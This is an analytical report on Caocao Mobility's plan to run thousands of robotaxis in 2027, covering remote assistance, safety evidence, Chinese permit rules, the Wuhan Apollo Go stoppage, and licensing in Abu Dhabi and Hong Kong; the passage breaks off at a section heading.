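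If that doesn't work, RAS allows a "takeover when necessary", as the March announcement put it. Hangzhou requires Level 4 cars to have a remote-control mode, so staff can presumably move a car remotely for a short distance. As a last resort, somebody has to fetch the car. Zhao, the RoboX technology chief, listed on-site rescue among the extra costs of a robotaxi in his interview with Wallstreetcn.

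Remote staff can't prevent most crashes. Even with a perfect connection, an operator would need about two seconds to notice a child running into the road and react, and a car going 50 kilometres an hour travels 28 metres in that time. RAS can help a car that has stopped and limit the harm after an accident, but the driving system has to avoid the accident.

At first, Hangzhou requires one remote operator for every car, so moving the operator out of the car saves no labour. A company can apply to let one person watch several cars after it has logged 100,000 kilometres without a serious traffic violation or a crash that was mainly the fault of the company or its vehicle. A fleet of 100 busy taxis would cover that distance in five days. Caocao has not said whether it has applied. Sharing operators would save money, but if many cars stopped at once, as robotaxis did in Wuhan, most would have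 to wait for help.

### Who makes the driving system?

Caocao relies on its sister companies for self-driving software. The current system, G-ASD, comes from Afari Technology, a Chongqing company known until 2025 as the car and motorcycle maker Lifan. Geely is a major shareholder in Afari, whose chairman, Yin Qi, co-founded Megvii, a Chinese company known for facial recognition. Geely also uses versions of G-ASD for driver assistance in its private cars, which gives Afari far more customers than Caocao's small fleet could.

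The first pilots apparently used different software. *Lotus Robotics and CaoCao Mobility team up on robotaxi service in China* (James, 2025) named Lotus Robotics, another Geely-backed company, as Caocao's partner, as did EVMagz. Caocao's launch announcement credited only Geely. If the supplier changed between the two generations, the 15,000 kilometres from early 2025 are weak evidence of how the current cars drive.

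That announcement also called the system "full-stack self-developed", which makes sense only if "self" means the whole Geely group. Caocao spent 104.8 million yuan on research and development in the first half of 2026, about 1 per cent of revenue, according to its interim results. That covers all of its research, including work on the ride-hailing platform. It spent almost eight times as much on commissions to the apps that send it customers.

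Research spending fell by 14 per cent from a year earlier, but only because Caocao granted its staff less in shares. Excluding share-based pay, it rose 8.1 per cent to 96.5 million yuan, which Caocao attributes to hiring more people for robotaxis and AI. The extra 7 million yuan or so could employ perhaps a few dozen engineers for six months. Caocao is clearly not funding the development of a Level 4 driving system with this budget.

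This division of labour is sensible as long as the supplier delivers. Zhao told Wallstreetcn that data from Geely's production cars helps engineers find rare situations on the road, while Caocao's ride data shows where and when customers need a car. Neither company could easily collect both. But Caocao can't fix a serious weakness in the driving software by itself, and Afari has to balance Caocao's needs against those of Geely's much larger private-car business.

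Zhao also argued that Level 4 cars can already operate continuously in limited settings, so the remaining work is to run whole fleets and make money from them. That may be true of the industry's leaders, but it doesn't seem to fit Caocao, which announced in December that it still has to validate driverless operation in its two most important cities.

### What is known about safety

The only distance Caocao has made public is the 15,000 kilometres from the first half of 2025. It has not disclosed how far the cars in Binjiang have driven without an operator. It has also published no crash rate for its robotaxis and no count of how often safety operators or remote staff intervene. In July it presented a framework for "trustworthy" robotaxis, which describes backup systems and responsibilities but contains no test results.

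The OECD's *Cao Cao Mobility Launches Driverless Robotaxi Testing in Hangzhou* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, notes that nobody had reported any harm. This offers little reassurance, because the summary is AI-generated and dates from the day the test began.

Hangzhou's rules let a company remove the safety operator only after each car has driven for at least 1,000 kilometres and 240 hours in the area without a serious traffic violation or a crash for which the company or its vehicle is mainly to blame. At an average of 20 kilometres an hour, 240 hours comes to 4,800 kilometres. An outside body must also assess the car's ability to drive without a person. Caocao presumably met these conditions, which is some indirect evidence that its cars can handle ordinary traffic in Binjiang for weeks without a serious mistake.

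But the conditions allow remote staff to trigger the car's safety procedure up to once every 100 kilometres. A taxi that drives 200 kilometres a day could need this twice a day and still qualify. That may be tolerable when every car has its own operator, but it would be a serious problem for a fleet of thousands. Caocao's actual rate could be far lower, but the company has not published it.

The city should know much more than the public does. Companies must send it an analysis of every crash within three working days. It may also commission yearly assessments by an outside body and publish them. A published assessment would be the most useful new evidence on Caocao's cars.

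Good data from a few months would still not show that the cars are as safe as human drivers, because serious crashes are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers in a Chinese city have one serious crash every 10 million kilometres. If Caocao's cars crashed as often, their chance of driving *n* kilometres without a serious crash would be e^(−*n*/10,000,000). This chance falls to 5 per cent at about 30 million kilometres, so the cars would have to drive that far without a serious crash to rule out luck with the usual 95 per cent confidence.

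The 15,000 kilometres from 2025 are one two-thousandth of the 30 million required. On the same assumption, human drivers would cover that distance without a serious crash 99.85 per cent of the time. Caocao's 250 current cars would need 600 days to reach 30 million kilometres if each drove 200 kilometres a day. A single serious crash along the way would raise the requirement to about 47 million.

The test is also much harder to pass than it sounds. Cars as safe as human drivers would average three serious crashes in 30 million kilometres, so they would nearly always fail. Even cars ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time. Kilometres driven with a safety operator aboard are also weaker evidence of safety, because the operator may have prevented a crash.

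Minor crashes are more common, so they provide evidence sooner. If human drivers have one every 500,000 kilometres, Caocao would need 1.5 million kilometres without one, which its present fleet could drive in a month. A low rate of minor crashes would be a good sign, though it would not prove that serious ones are rare too. Caocao could publish the figures now.

The Eva Cab will need its own safety record. At 200 kilometres a day each, 3,000 Eva Cabs would cover 30 million kilometres in 50 days, but by then thousands of them would already be carrying the public.

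## Will mainland Chinese regulators allow it in 2027?

Regulators probably won't allow thousands of Eva Cabs in 2027. Chinese cities may well let Caocao test some that year, but a fully commercial service also needs national approval of the vehicle. So far the industry ministry has announced such approvals only for two Level 3 models, which require a driver to take over when the system alerts them. A draft rule from October 2026 could also delay the Eva Cab's approval until 2028.

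### Five separate permissions

A robotaxi company in China deals with a national ministry over the car and with city governments over almost everything else.

| Permission | Who grants it | Can a car without a steering wheel get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the vehicle type | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Only by exception |
| Road-test permit | City industry, transport and police departments together | Only where the city doesn't insist on a manual driving mode |
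| Removal of the safety operator | The same city departments | In principle, after test mileage that is hard to collect without controls |
| Permission to charge fares | The city, often through its transport department | In principle, after the earlier tests |
| Passenger-transport licence | Transport authorities | In Shanghai, only after approval of the vehicle type |

Most of the details below come from *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an index of laws and standards on NewlyPossible.org. Its compiler prepared it with AI models and warns that only the official texts are authoritative.

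The industry ministry keeps a catalogue of the models that manufacturers may sell for road use. A converted robotaxi has an advantage because its base car is usually already listed, but the Eva Cab has no ordinary version, so it lacks this advantage. In November 2023, the ministry and three others opened a pilot scheme for approving Level 3 and Level 4 cars. They announced nine groups of participants in June 2024, and the first two approvals followed in December 2025. If Geely applied in January 2027 and waited the same eighteen months, it would get approval in the summer of 2028. Geely might wait less time, since the first cases in a new scheme tend to be slow, but it would be seeking approval for a higher level of automation than the first two approvals covered.

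The ministry's general rules let a manufacturer request an exemption when new technology prevents a vehicle from meeting a requirement. Geely will probably need an exemption for the missing controls but has not announced an application.

Since March 2026, Shenzhen's traffic police have been able to register Level 3 and Level 4 cars that are in the city's own catalogue rather than the national one, for use within the city. But Shenzhen's 2022 regulations required Level 4 cars to have a manual driving mode, and exempted only Level 5 cars, which can drive themselves in all conditions. An amended version took effect in July 2026 and may have relaxed this requirement.

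Several cities license vehicles with no driver's seat, but they put them in a separate class of slow vehicles for deliveries, street cleaning and similar work. Shenzhen's Longgang district limits the class to vehicles that carry no passengers. Pingshan, another Shenzhen district, normally caps their speed at 45 kilometres an hour, and Shanghai excludes them from its robotaxi rules. The Eva Cab doesn't fit this class, though Caocao's delivery vans may.

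The Eva Cab's most likely way onto the road is a test permit, which comes with a temporary number plate. City departments share the job of granting these permits under national rules from 2021. Xiamen's draft rules, 厦门市工信局's *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则（2026年版）（征求意见稿）* (2026), would have the industry bureau check the car's approval status, the traffic police issue the plates and the transport bureau handle paid operation. The car's lack of manual controls is also a problem for test permits. For example, Jining, a city in Shandong, requires test cars to be able to switch between manual and automated driving.

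Pingshan's rules show how a company can get permission to remove the safety operator. A new type of car generally needs 15,000 kilometres of road tests in the district, which up to five identical cars can share. It then needs 8,000 kilometres with an empty driver's seat before it can begin driverless demonstration rides. Each car must then complete 1,000 kilometres or 240 hours of those rides before it can charge for them. At 200 kilometres a day, the driving would take about two months, with five cars finishing the first stage in 15 days, one car finishing the second in 40, and each car finishing the last in five. The city's reviews between stages probably take longer, and an Eva Cab would probably need temporary controls for the first stage.

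Many cities call paid pilot rides "demonstration operation". Xpeng received a licence for them in Guangzhou in October 2026, and China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) describes this stage as the final major test before commercial approval. Approval for full commercial service is harder to get. Under measures Shanghai issued on 27 October, a commercial robotaxi must appear in the industry ministry's catalogue and have a normal registration, and its operator needs a road-transport licence and an operating permit for the vehicle. Caocao's experience with ride-hailing licences should help with the paperwork, but those licences are designed for services with qualified human drivers.

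### What happened in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, in central China. Traffic police started getting emergency calls at around 9 p.m., according to EVMagz. The cars blocked lanes on the city's second and third ring roads and on elevated roads, where a stationary car is especially dangerous.

In a video cited by The Express Tribune (2026), a traffic police officer said that 100 or more Baidu robotaxis had stalled in Wuhan. A later account, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (数智研究社, 2026), gives 80 to 100. Some passengers spent nearly two hours in the cars. They could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police instead. According to 数智研究社, passengers got no effective help from the SOS button or the phone on the rear screen. Nobody reported an injury, but videos described in *Baidu robotaxi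 outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) showed that other cars had run into the back of some of the robotaxis.

The police provisionally blamed a "system failure", and Apollo Go's customer service staff cited network problems. 数智研究社 gives the fullest explanation, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and each performed a minimal-risk manoeuvre, stopping where it was. This is likely, since only a shared cause could plausibly stop so many cars at once, but it has not been established. Baidu had still not commented on the cause by the end of April.

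If that explanation is right, each car did roughly what its designers intended. Stopping is often sensible for one confused car. But according to Kim (2026) in *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태*, the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr argued that dozens of cars stopping together create a new danger for the whole city. The backup also failed for the same reason as the main system, because the connection to remote help was down just when passengers needed it. Caocao's remote help also depends on a mobile connection.

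Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the next day. Kim reported in mid-July that the company was resuming in stages, but 数智研究社 found on 9 July that most of the cars were still under covers in remote car parks. The second account is more specific and probably more accurate for Wuhan on 9 July.

### The pause on new permits

In April, the industry ministry and two other agencies called a meeting with officials from cities that had robotaxis or pilots, and told local governments to review their own operations and tighten monitoring. On 29 April, Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that China had stopped issuing new Level 4 licences (carried by Malaysia's The Star as *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, 2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the report and the ministries did not answer questions, according to The Standard's *China suspends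 new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. Later reports that permits had resumed make Bloomberg's report credible.

The pause stopped companies from adding robotaxis to their fleets, starting test projects or entering new cities. Existing services outside Wuhan could continue, and Pony.ai and WeRide said theirs were running normally.

Regulators resumed issuing permits in July, after a national pause of nearly three months. Tessier (2026) reports in *Robotaxis en Chine* that Momenta, a Chinese driving-software company, was among the first to get one, but that it covered only road tests in Shenzhen. Tessier adds that each city still had to complete its own safety review before allowing new tests.

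On 1 April, the morning after the Wuhan stoppage, Caocao announced that it had a permit to test in Hangzhou without a safety operator. On 24 April, five days before the news of the pause, Gong promised thousands of robotaxis. He may not have known that new permits had stopped, but he would certainly have known about Wuhan. The Hangzhou test began on 27 July, within days of the first reports that permits had resumed. The pause is the most obvious explanation for the four-month wait, although Caocao has never confirmed it.

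Caocao's fleet nevertheless grew by about 50 cars between spring and the end of June. Caocao may have had permits for the extra cars before the pause, or it may be counting cars that are still waiting for permits. If it is counting waiting cars, its fleet figures are a less useful guide to what regulators allow.

This was at least the second freeze in two years. Regulators also stopped approvals for several months from late 2024, after people in Wuhan protested that Apollo Go would take taxi drivers' jobs. Together, the two freezes cover roughly a quarter of the time between late 2024 and December 2026. Another freeze in the second half of 2027 would make Caocao miss its target, even if another company caused it.

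### New rules for new models

China's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 autonomous-driving systems, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027 and replaces a voluntary 2024 standard. The national standards authorities approved it on 30 July 2026, and the industry ministry announced it on 4 August, according to People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reported that the final text was public by 1 September.

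The approval draft requires a car to carry out a reasonable control strategy with its own onboard systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, according to 数智研究社. The final standard also covers remote assistance, so it presumably keeps some form of this clause. The clause's effect depends largely on what testers accept as "reasonable". Baidu's cars in Wuhan apparently also acted on their own when they lost contact, by stopping in traffic. A useful rule would require a car to drive on to a safe place whenever its sensors and brakes still work.

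For a new model such as the Eva Cab, the standard requires three kinds of evidence, set out in the ministry's announcement, which Legal Daily (2026) reprinted:

- The manufacturer must show that it can manage safety throughout the car's life, from design to the period after deployment.
- It must submit a safety file on the product.
- An independent laboratory must then confirm the system's abilities in simulation, on a test track and on public roads.

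The automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver. No laboratory can drive far enough to prove this from crash statistics, so the result will depend mainly on the safety file and which scenarios are tested. The ministry will enforce the standard when it approves vehicle types, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026).

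Meeting the standard will take Geely time and money, but the standard may also help. Until now, a company seeking Level 4 approval has had to go through a pilot scheme with few precedents. From July 2027 it will know which tests it has to pass. The date is inconvenient because Geely, if it keeps to its earlier plan, will start mass production in the first half of 2027, before the standard applies. It would still be foolish not to design the cars to meet it.

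A draft notice of 10 October 2026 is a bigger threat to the timetable. In it, the industry ministry and three other agencies propose that manufacturers test new vehicles for reliability over at least 30,000 kilometres, and in different weather for at least a year, including two winters and one summer. The proposal covers innovative products that affect safety, including cars with automated driving. Geely and Caocao announced the first Eva Cab engineering prototype on 20 October. If testing began then, the second winter would be 2027–28, so Geely could not finish before early 2028.

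The agencies took comments on the draft notice until 10 November and have not issued a final version. They may still soften it, exempt models already in development, or accept winter tests done in the southern hemisphere, where carmakers often go in July. But if they adopt the draft unchanged and apply it to the Eva Cab, approval in 2027 is practically impossible.

A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which had its first reading in August 2026, would require automated cars to pass a test of compliance with traffic rules before approval. It would also make the manufacturer, which for the Eva Cab would be Geely rather than Caocao, responsible for traffic violations that happen while the system is driving. The standard for the new test is due around July 2027 and would take effect a year after publication, so the test matters more for the growth that Gong expects from 2028 than for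 the first cars.

### Which five cities?

Caocao has not published a list of the five mainland cities. Hangzhou and Suzhou, where it plans to deploy the Eva Cab first, are nearly certain to be among them.

Shanghai is the strongest candidate for a third location. On 3 August 2026, Caocao signed an agreement with Dazhong Transportation, an established Shanghai taxi and fleet operator, to explore robotaxi services in the city and the wider Yangtze River Delta. *CaoCao Inc., Dazhong Transportation plan Shanghai Robotaxi partnership* (Monika, 2026) reports that the companies disclosed no launch date, fleet size or initial area. They will start with limited demonstrations and expand only when the rules allow. Caocao had already announced plans for 100 robotaxis in Shanghai with another partner, Shanghai International Automobile City.

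Dazhong could help Caocao respond to breakdowns. If a test car without a safety operator breaks down in Shanghai, the city's new measures require the company to send somebody to the scene within 15 minutes. Dazhong has drivers and depots in the city, and without them Caocao would have to build its own rescue service. Even with Dazhong's help, a stoppage of 100 cars, like the one in Wuhan, would require staff at 100 places within 15 minutes.

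Zhuhai and Xi'an seem the most likely choices for the last two places because Caocao already has robotaxis in both. Caocao also has some in Wuzhen, and the regional rules encourage experiments in Tongxiang, the small city that includes it, but Wuzhen is a tourist town with little need for hundreds of taxis. Shenzhen's separate catalogue might make it attractive for a car with no steering wheel, though Caocao has not announced a fleet there. The best guess is therefore Hangzhou, Suzhou, Shanghai, Zhuhai and Xi'an, but there is a fair chance that the last two are wrong.

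### Will permits come by the thousand?

The optimistic case starts with central policy. In September 2026, nine national agencies published a car industry plan that calls for large-scale use of automated vehicles by 2030. China also wants to compete with American companies such as Waymo, which gives officials a reason not to hold the industry back for long. After Wuhan, they paused new permits for only about three months, and by October Xpeng had permission to charge passengers. According to Kim, 36Kr sees a shift from cautious waiting to "orderly opening".

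But under the national plan, highly automated driving would reach only motorways, urban expressways and "some urban roads" by 2030. The plan sets no quota for robotaxis and does not require any city to license a given number in 2027.

Shanghai could meet its passenger target for large-scale automated driving with fewer than 1,000 taxis. In January 2026 the city published *上海高级别自动驾驶引领区“模速智行”行动计划* (2026), a plan to use Level 4 taxis, buses and lorries at scale by 2027. It aims to open 2,000 square kilometres, about a third of the municipality, to automated driving and to carry more than 6 million passengers. If each taxi carried 20 people a day, or 7,300 a year, about 820 taxis could meet the passenger target in one year, even if buses carried none. Caocao would share that total with every other robotaxi company in Shanghai.

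City officials also have good reasons to go slowly. They have to deal with traffic jams and angry taxi drivers, and they can wait for a rival city to prove the technology first. Their rules let them control growth in small steps. In Shanghai, a test car without a safety operator needs its own remote safety officer by default, and with special approval one officer can cover up to three cars. At that limit, 3,000 cars on the road would need 1,000 officers on duty at once. During demonstration operation, the city must also approve software updates before a company installs them, which slows the repair of faults that appear after launch.

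For 2027, the cities' caution matters more than national ambition. If Caocao sent 2,000 Eva Cabs to the mainland, its five cities would have to take an average of 400 each. Even Hangzhou, where Geely has its headquarters, had only about 100 Caocao robotaxis in July 2026, all with steering wheels. National ambition could matter more by 2030, because cities can open more roads and relax staffing ratios once the cars have a good record.

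## What is in place in Abu Dhabi and Hong Kong?

Caocao has partners in both places but has not announced any robotaxis on the road in either. It has signed three agreements in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and the most specific one called for road tests in Abu Dhabi before the end of 2026. In Hong Kong, it is preparing a ride-hailing business with human drivers, but its robotaxi plan there has no date. The two places together could plausibly take about 100 Eva Cabs in 2027, a small part of the thousands that Gong promised.

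### Three agreements in the Emirates

Neither Caocao nor its partners have announced a number of cars under any of the three agreements.

| Date | Partner | What Caocao is to do | Date for the first cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 November 2025 | Abu Dhabi Investment Office, a government body that attracts companies | Study and pilot robotaxis and battery-swap cars, and open a regional office | None |
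| June 2026 | K2, a technology company under the Abu Dhabi government | Supply cars, technical support and training | 2026 |
| 25 November 2026 | Ras Al Khaimah Transport Authority | Supply passenger and delivery vehicles for a pilot, then run and maintain them | None |

The first and third are memorandums of understanding. Companies and governments usually sign these before they have agreed on money, dates or liability, and either side can normally withdraw.

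CaoCao (2025) described its first memorandum, signed with the Abu Dhabi Investment Office, as the start of its global robotaxi expansion, but the press release in TechNode Global's *CaoCao Inc. and Abu Dhabi Investment Office Sign MoU* (2025) promised only feasibility studies and pilot projects. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Abu Dhabi Investment Office partners with China's CaoCao to advance smart mobility* (2025) was a little more definite, stating that the first phase would consist of commercial pilots. The memorandum also covers battery swapping, which the Eva Cab supports, but neither side has said how many stations Abu Dhabi would get or who would pay for them.

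The Investment Office announced 29 agreements on autonomous mobility on the same day, according to AAP's *Abu Dhabi Investment Office announces 29 strategic partnerships* (2025). Didi, Caocao's larger rival in China, also signed with the office that month and planned to test robotaxis in the UAE in 2026, according to Gasgoo's *DiDi to launch Robotaxi pilot operations in the UAE this year*.

The K2 agreement is the most useful of the three because it has a deadline. CaoCao (2026) announced on 26 June that the partners would begin road tests in Abu Dhabi and planned to deploy a first batch of robotaxis "this year". K2 would provide test sites and the infrastructure to run the cars. The company did not name the driving software in the announcement, but it would presumably be the Afari system it uses in China.

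K2 also works with Caocao's competitors. Its robotaxi business, AutoGo, is Baidu's partner in Abu Dhabi, and K2 has agreed to run autonomous buses with WeRide, according to Zawya's *K2 and WeRide to operate autonomous buses in Abu Dhabi* (2026). This helps Caocao because K2 already knows how to get a driverless service approved. But K2 can also compare Caocao's cars with Baidu's every day, and it has little reason to wait if Caocao is late.

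The third agreement is for Ras Al Khaimah, a much smaller emirate in the north. *CaoCao Inc. partners with RAKTA to pilot autonomous mobility services* (Monika, 2026) reports that the partners will explore robotaxis, including passenger shuttles, in designated areas. LUMO, K2's mobility operator, will take part. The pilot is supposed to measure safety, efficiency and how much of the day the cars are in use, and the results will inform any further cooperation.

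WeRide is ahead of Caocao there as well. It had already signed a memorandum with the same authority and planned to take bookings in the city centre from early 2026, at first with a safety officer aboard, according to Middle East AI News' *WeRide expands into Ras Al Khaimah*. Geely builds WeRide's car for the service, the GXR, so it benefits whichever company wins the business.

Caocao announced the K2 agreement together with one for Europe, under which May Mobility, an American driving-software company, would supply the driving system and Caocao would own and run the fleet. Vimal (2026) reports in *CaoCao and May Mobility target Europe in robotaxi partnership* that the European agreement covers feasibility assessments and pilots in selected markets. The agreement suggests that Caocao is willing to use software from outside the Geely group, but Europe was not on Gong's list for 2027.

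### Has a Caocao car driven in Abu Dhabi?

Caocao's robotaxis are probably not on public roads in Abu Dhabi. Payne (2026) describes a plan to begin testing and to deploy cars later in the year, although the article's headline, *Abu Dhabi deploys CaoCao robotaxis*, suggests they are already deployed. Seven weeks later, Caocao told investors that it was still assessing suitable uses in Abu Dhabi and Dubai and was in "ongoing dialogue" with regulators, industry partners and prospective customers.

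The Ras Al Khaimah announcement in late November was an obvious occasion to mention any tests in Abu Dhabi, but Monika's account of it lists Caocao's earlier work in the country as a memorandum and a partnership, with no tests, permits or vehicles. Caocao publicises even its memorandums, so it would very likely have announced a road test, though a few cars may have run on a closed site without publicity. Caocao will miss the date it set in June unless a road test begins in the last weeks of December.

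### How Abu Dhabi licenses driverless services

Abu Dhabi has no separate law on autonomous vehicles. The emirate's transport regulator, the Integrated Transport Centre, decides whether to grant each service a permit, and a government council for autonomous systems supervises it. Bracewell (2026), a law firm with an office in Dubai, describes the procedure. A company must show that it is ready to operate safely, and its cars must pass tests of their performance, sensors and reactions to traffic in Abu Dhabi. Once the service starts, the regulator monitors the cars live on a digital platform that logs incidents and violations.

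This arrangement gives officials more freedom than their mainland counterparts. They can judge an unusual car on its merits without first having to fit it into a national catalogue, which should help a vehicle with no steering wheel. One uncertainty remains at the federal level. A 2024 traffic law leaves the conditions for inspecting, registering and licensing self-driving cars to the UAE Cabinet, and in August 2026 Bracewell still listed the necessary decision as something to watch for. That decision could make approval easier or harder for a car without manual controls.

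The requirement for local tests is hard to reconcile with Gong's promise that production, delivery and deployment would be almost simultaneous. Caocao could shorten the wait by testing its software in Abu Dhabi on second-generation cars and then flying in a few early Eva Cabs, but it would still have to run at least some of the tests on the new vehicle. The heat alone would justify this, because a lidar or computer that works well in Hangzhou in October may behave differently at 45°C. Dust on the lens may also affect the lidar.

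Dubai, which Caocao also mentions as a possible market, requires more paperwork. The manufacturer must certify that the vehicle has completed successful road trials in its home country or another approved place, and the operator must then test it in Dubai's climate. A delay in getting Chinese test permits would therefore also delay the Eva Cab's launch in Dubai.

### How long WeRide and Baidu needed

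WeRide first tested robotaxis in Abu Dhabi in late 2021. It began offering rides through Uber in December 2024, with safety operators aboard, and by the end of July 2025 its Abu Dhabi fleet had tripled and its service covered nearly half of the city's core areas, according to Qianlong.com's *WeRide Cooperates with Integrated Transport Centre to Expand Robotaxi Operations* (2025). It started driverless rides with Uber in November 2025, according to Lu's *From China to the Gulf*. Driverless service therefore began eleven months after the Uber launch and four years after the first tests.

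Baidu was faster. It announced its partnership with AutoGo in March 2025. Trials were under way by July, according to S&P Global Mobility, and Hit 96.7's *Autogo begins robotaxi trials in Abu Dhabi* reported that AutoGo planned full operations by 2026. In November, about eight months after the announcement, the regulator issued its first two permits for fully driverless commercial service, one to WeRide and the other to AutoGo and Baidu. A Baidu manager quoted by Aletihad said the partners had reached driverless testing "in just a few months".

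So a newcomer no longer needs four years, now that the regulator has a procedure and some experience. But Baidu came to Abu Dhabi after years of carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in China, so it could show officials millions of kilometres of records and had already trained people to run such a service. Caocao has a limited test in one district of Hangzhou, so WeRide's eleven months seem a better guide than Baidu's eight. If Caocao starts road tests in January 2027, eleven months would take it to December, and even eight would take it to September. Both dates assume that Caocao can test throughout with cars it already has.

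Fleets there have also started small. WeRide had a little over 100 robotaxis in the whole Middle East in the autumn of 2025, most of them in Abu Dhabi. Lu mentions the market leader's plans for more than 1,000 driverless cars in the UAE. In Dubai, Baidu aimed for 100 cars by the end of 2025 and at least 1,000 by 2028, according to S&P Global Mobility. Baidu has much more experience than Caocao, yet it allowed up to three years for that growth.

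### Hong Kong's pilot licences

Hong Kong has had special rules for autonomous vehicles since March 2024. A company needs a pilot licence from the Transport Department and a certificate for each vehicle. The licence can last up to five years and sets the area and conditions of the trial. Each vehicle must also have a backup operator, who sits in the car or, where the department permits it, monitors it remotely.

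Baidu received the first licence in November 2024, for ten cars in North Lantau, the area around the airport. The department initially allowed only one car on the road at a time, with the backup operator in the driver's seat. It later allowed Baidu into the new town of Tung Chung and part of Southern District, on Hong Kong Island. The scheme has since expanded to other kinds of vehicle, and in June 2026 the department issued a pilot licence for an autonomous bus.

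Baidu has worked in both places, which allows a rough comparison. In Abu Dhabi, it went from an announcement to a driverless permit in about eight months. In Hong Kong, its cars still carried backup operators a year after it received its licence. Progress was slower there partly because the roads are narrow, steep and crowded, and tall buildings interfere with satellite positioning. The regulator also prefers small steps.

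On 18 June 2026, Caocao announced plans for a robotaxi service that would make Hong Kong a global benchmark for its RoboX programme, according to Gasgoo's *Cao Cao Mobility unveils RoboX AI strategy* (2026). The company gave no starting date or fleet size, and it has not announced a pilot licence.

The Eva Cab has no controls for a backup operator in the cabin to use. Unless Geely adds some, the department would have to accept remote operators from the start, for a vehicle that is new to the city and a company that has no record there. Caocao could begin much more easily with a conventional car, but that would take up most of 2027.

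### A joint venture for drivers

The part of Caocao's Hong Kong plan that is further along has little to do with robotaxis. On the day of the June announcement, Caocao signed a framework agreement with Octopus, the company behind the card that most Hong Kong residents use on public transport. Octopus (2026) described the agreement's purpose as improving legal ride-hailing and supporting "smart mobility" in the longer term. The talk of combining human-driven and autonomous services came from Gong. In August, Caocao told investors it planned to form a joint venture with Octopus to advance ride-hailing, and its description of the venture did not mention robotaxis.

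The timing makes sense because Hong Kong is legalising ride-hailing. The legislature passed the law in October 2025. Most of it took effect on 3 August 2026, and the rest follows on 22 August 2027, according to news.gov.hk's *網約車服務專屬網頁明推出* (2026). The Transport Department's *Brief Description of Ride-hailing Services* lists the three approvals a legal trip needs: a permit for the car, another for the driver and a licence for the platform that takes the booking.

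The requirements for a platform favour large companies. Hong Kong Government's *TD invites interested platform companies to apply for ride-hailing service licences* (2026) lists them:

- The applicant must be registered in Hong Kong and keep an office and executives there.
- It must show that it operates lawfully in a city of at least 7.5 million people and has handled an average of 100,000 orders a day in each of two cities.
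- It needs paid-up capital of HK$50 million, plus bank deposits and a credit line of at least HK$30 million each.

A licence lasts up to five years and costs HK$1.2 million a year.

Octopus could hardly meet the second condition alone. Hong Kong has about 114,000 ride-hailing trips a day, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *香港網約車服務牌照將擇優而取 不設發牌上限* (2026), so a purely local platform would need nearly the whole market to reach 100,000 in even one city. Caocao can very likely meet the condition. Passengers booked rides worth 12.4 billion yuan through it in the first half of 2026 (its gross transaction value, or GTV), which is about 69 million yuan a day. At around 28 yuan a ride, that is roughly 2.5 million rides a day, so two cities with 4 per cent of those rides each would be enough. Hong Kong's transport secretary, Mable Chan, said the operating experience could come from outside the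 city and noted that companies often bid for government contracts in teams. In a joint venture, Octopus could contribute its local customers and Caocao its ride volume.

Applications for ride-hailing service licences closed on 30 October. Uber announced in LiveNews.co.nz's *Uber Submits Application for Ride-hailing Service Licence* (2026) that it had applied, but it is unclear whether Caocao and Octopus did. If they missed the deadline, they may have to wait for another round or work with a licensed company. The government expected to issue the first licences no earlier than the end of November.

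A platform licence alone would not allow Caocao to run Eva Cabs in Hong Kong. Each ride-hailing car there is tied to one person, and only its registered owner may drive it for hire, according to Caixin's *香港网约车发牌进入倒计时 1.6万人报考司机资格考试* (2026). A company therefore cannot own a fleet and hire drivers, which is one of the ways Caocao works on the mainland, and a driverless car cannot meet the rule. The first permits for ride-hailing cars will also be limited to 10,000. The Transport Department will invite applications early in 2027 and draw lots if it receives too many, according to news.gov.hk's *網約車駕駛許可證下周起接受申請* (2026). Chan said the limit was not rigid and that officials would review it using operating data, as 徐 (2026) reports in *香港將展開網約車發牌 上限1萬個*.

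Ride-hailing could still help Caocao's robotaxis later. It would give the company customers who already use its app and a working relationship with the Transport Department. If the department allows driverless cars to serve the public in large numbers, Caocao could use human drivers to fill gaps in their coverage. But the joint venture first needs a licence, drivers and passengers, and it will be competing with Uber for all of them.

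### Driving on the left

Hong Kong drives on the left, unlike the mainland and Abu Dhabi. The Eva Cab's hardware is easier to adapt to this than an ordinary car's because it has no steering wheel. Hong Kong normally registers only cars with the steering wheel on the right, so Caocao would need a right-hand-drive version of any conventional robotaxi it brought in. Geely would still have to adjust the Eva Cab's headlights, whose dipped beams reach further on the kerb side to avoid dazzling oncoming drivers, and make sure passengers can board from the left. If the production car has doors on both sides, boarding from the left may require only a software change.

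The driving software needs much more work. In Hong Kong, the car must give way to oncoming traffic on right turns rather than left turns, go round roundabouts clockwise, and end its minimal-risk manoeuvre at the left-hand kerb. When it pulls out of a side road, the nearest traffic comes from the right. Software trained mostly on mainland roads will have learned many behaviours that are dangerous in Hong Kong, including some that its engineers never wrote down as rules.

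Engineers can start adapting the software by mirroring recorded scenes, which produces plausible left-hand traffic but also reverses the writing on signs. Mirroring can't supply what the recordings lack, such as Hong Kong's trams and road markings. Caocao would therefore need a new map and a long period of local testing. Baidu's trials show that a Chinese company can make the change, but that it takes time.

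Gong has spoken of connecting rides within Hong Kong with trips across the boundary to the mainland. A robotaxi on such a route would have to switch sides of the road and hold permits in both places, so cross-boundary trips are unlikely to be among the first services.

### What the two places could take in 2027

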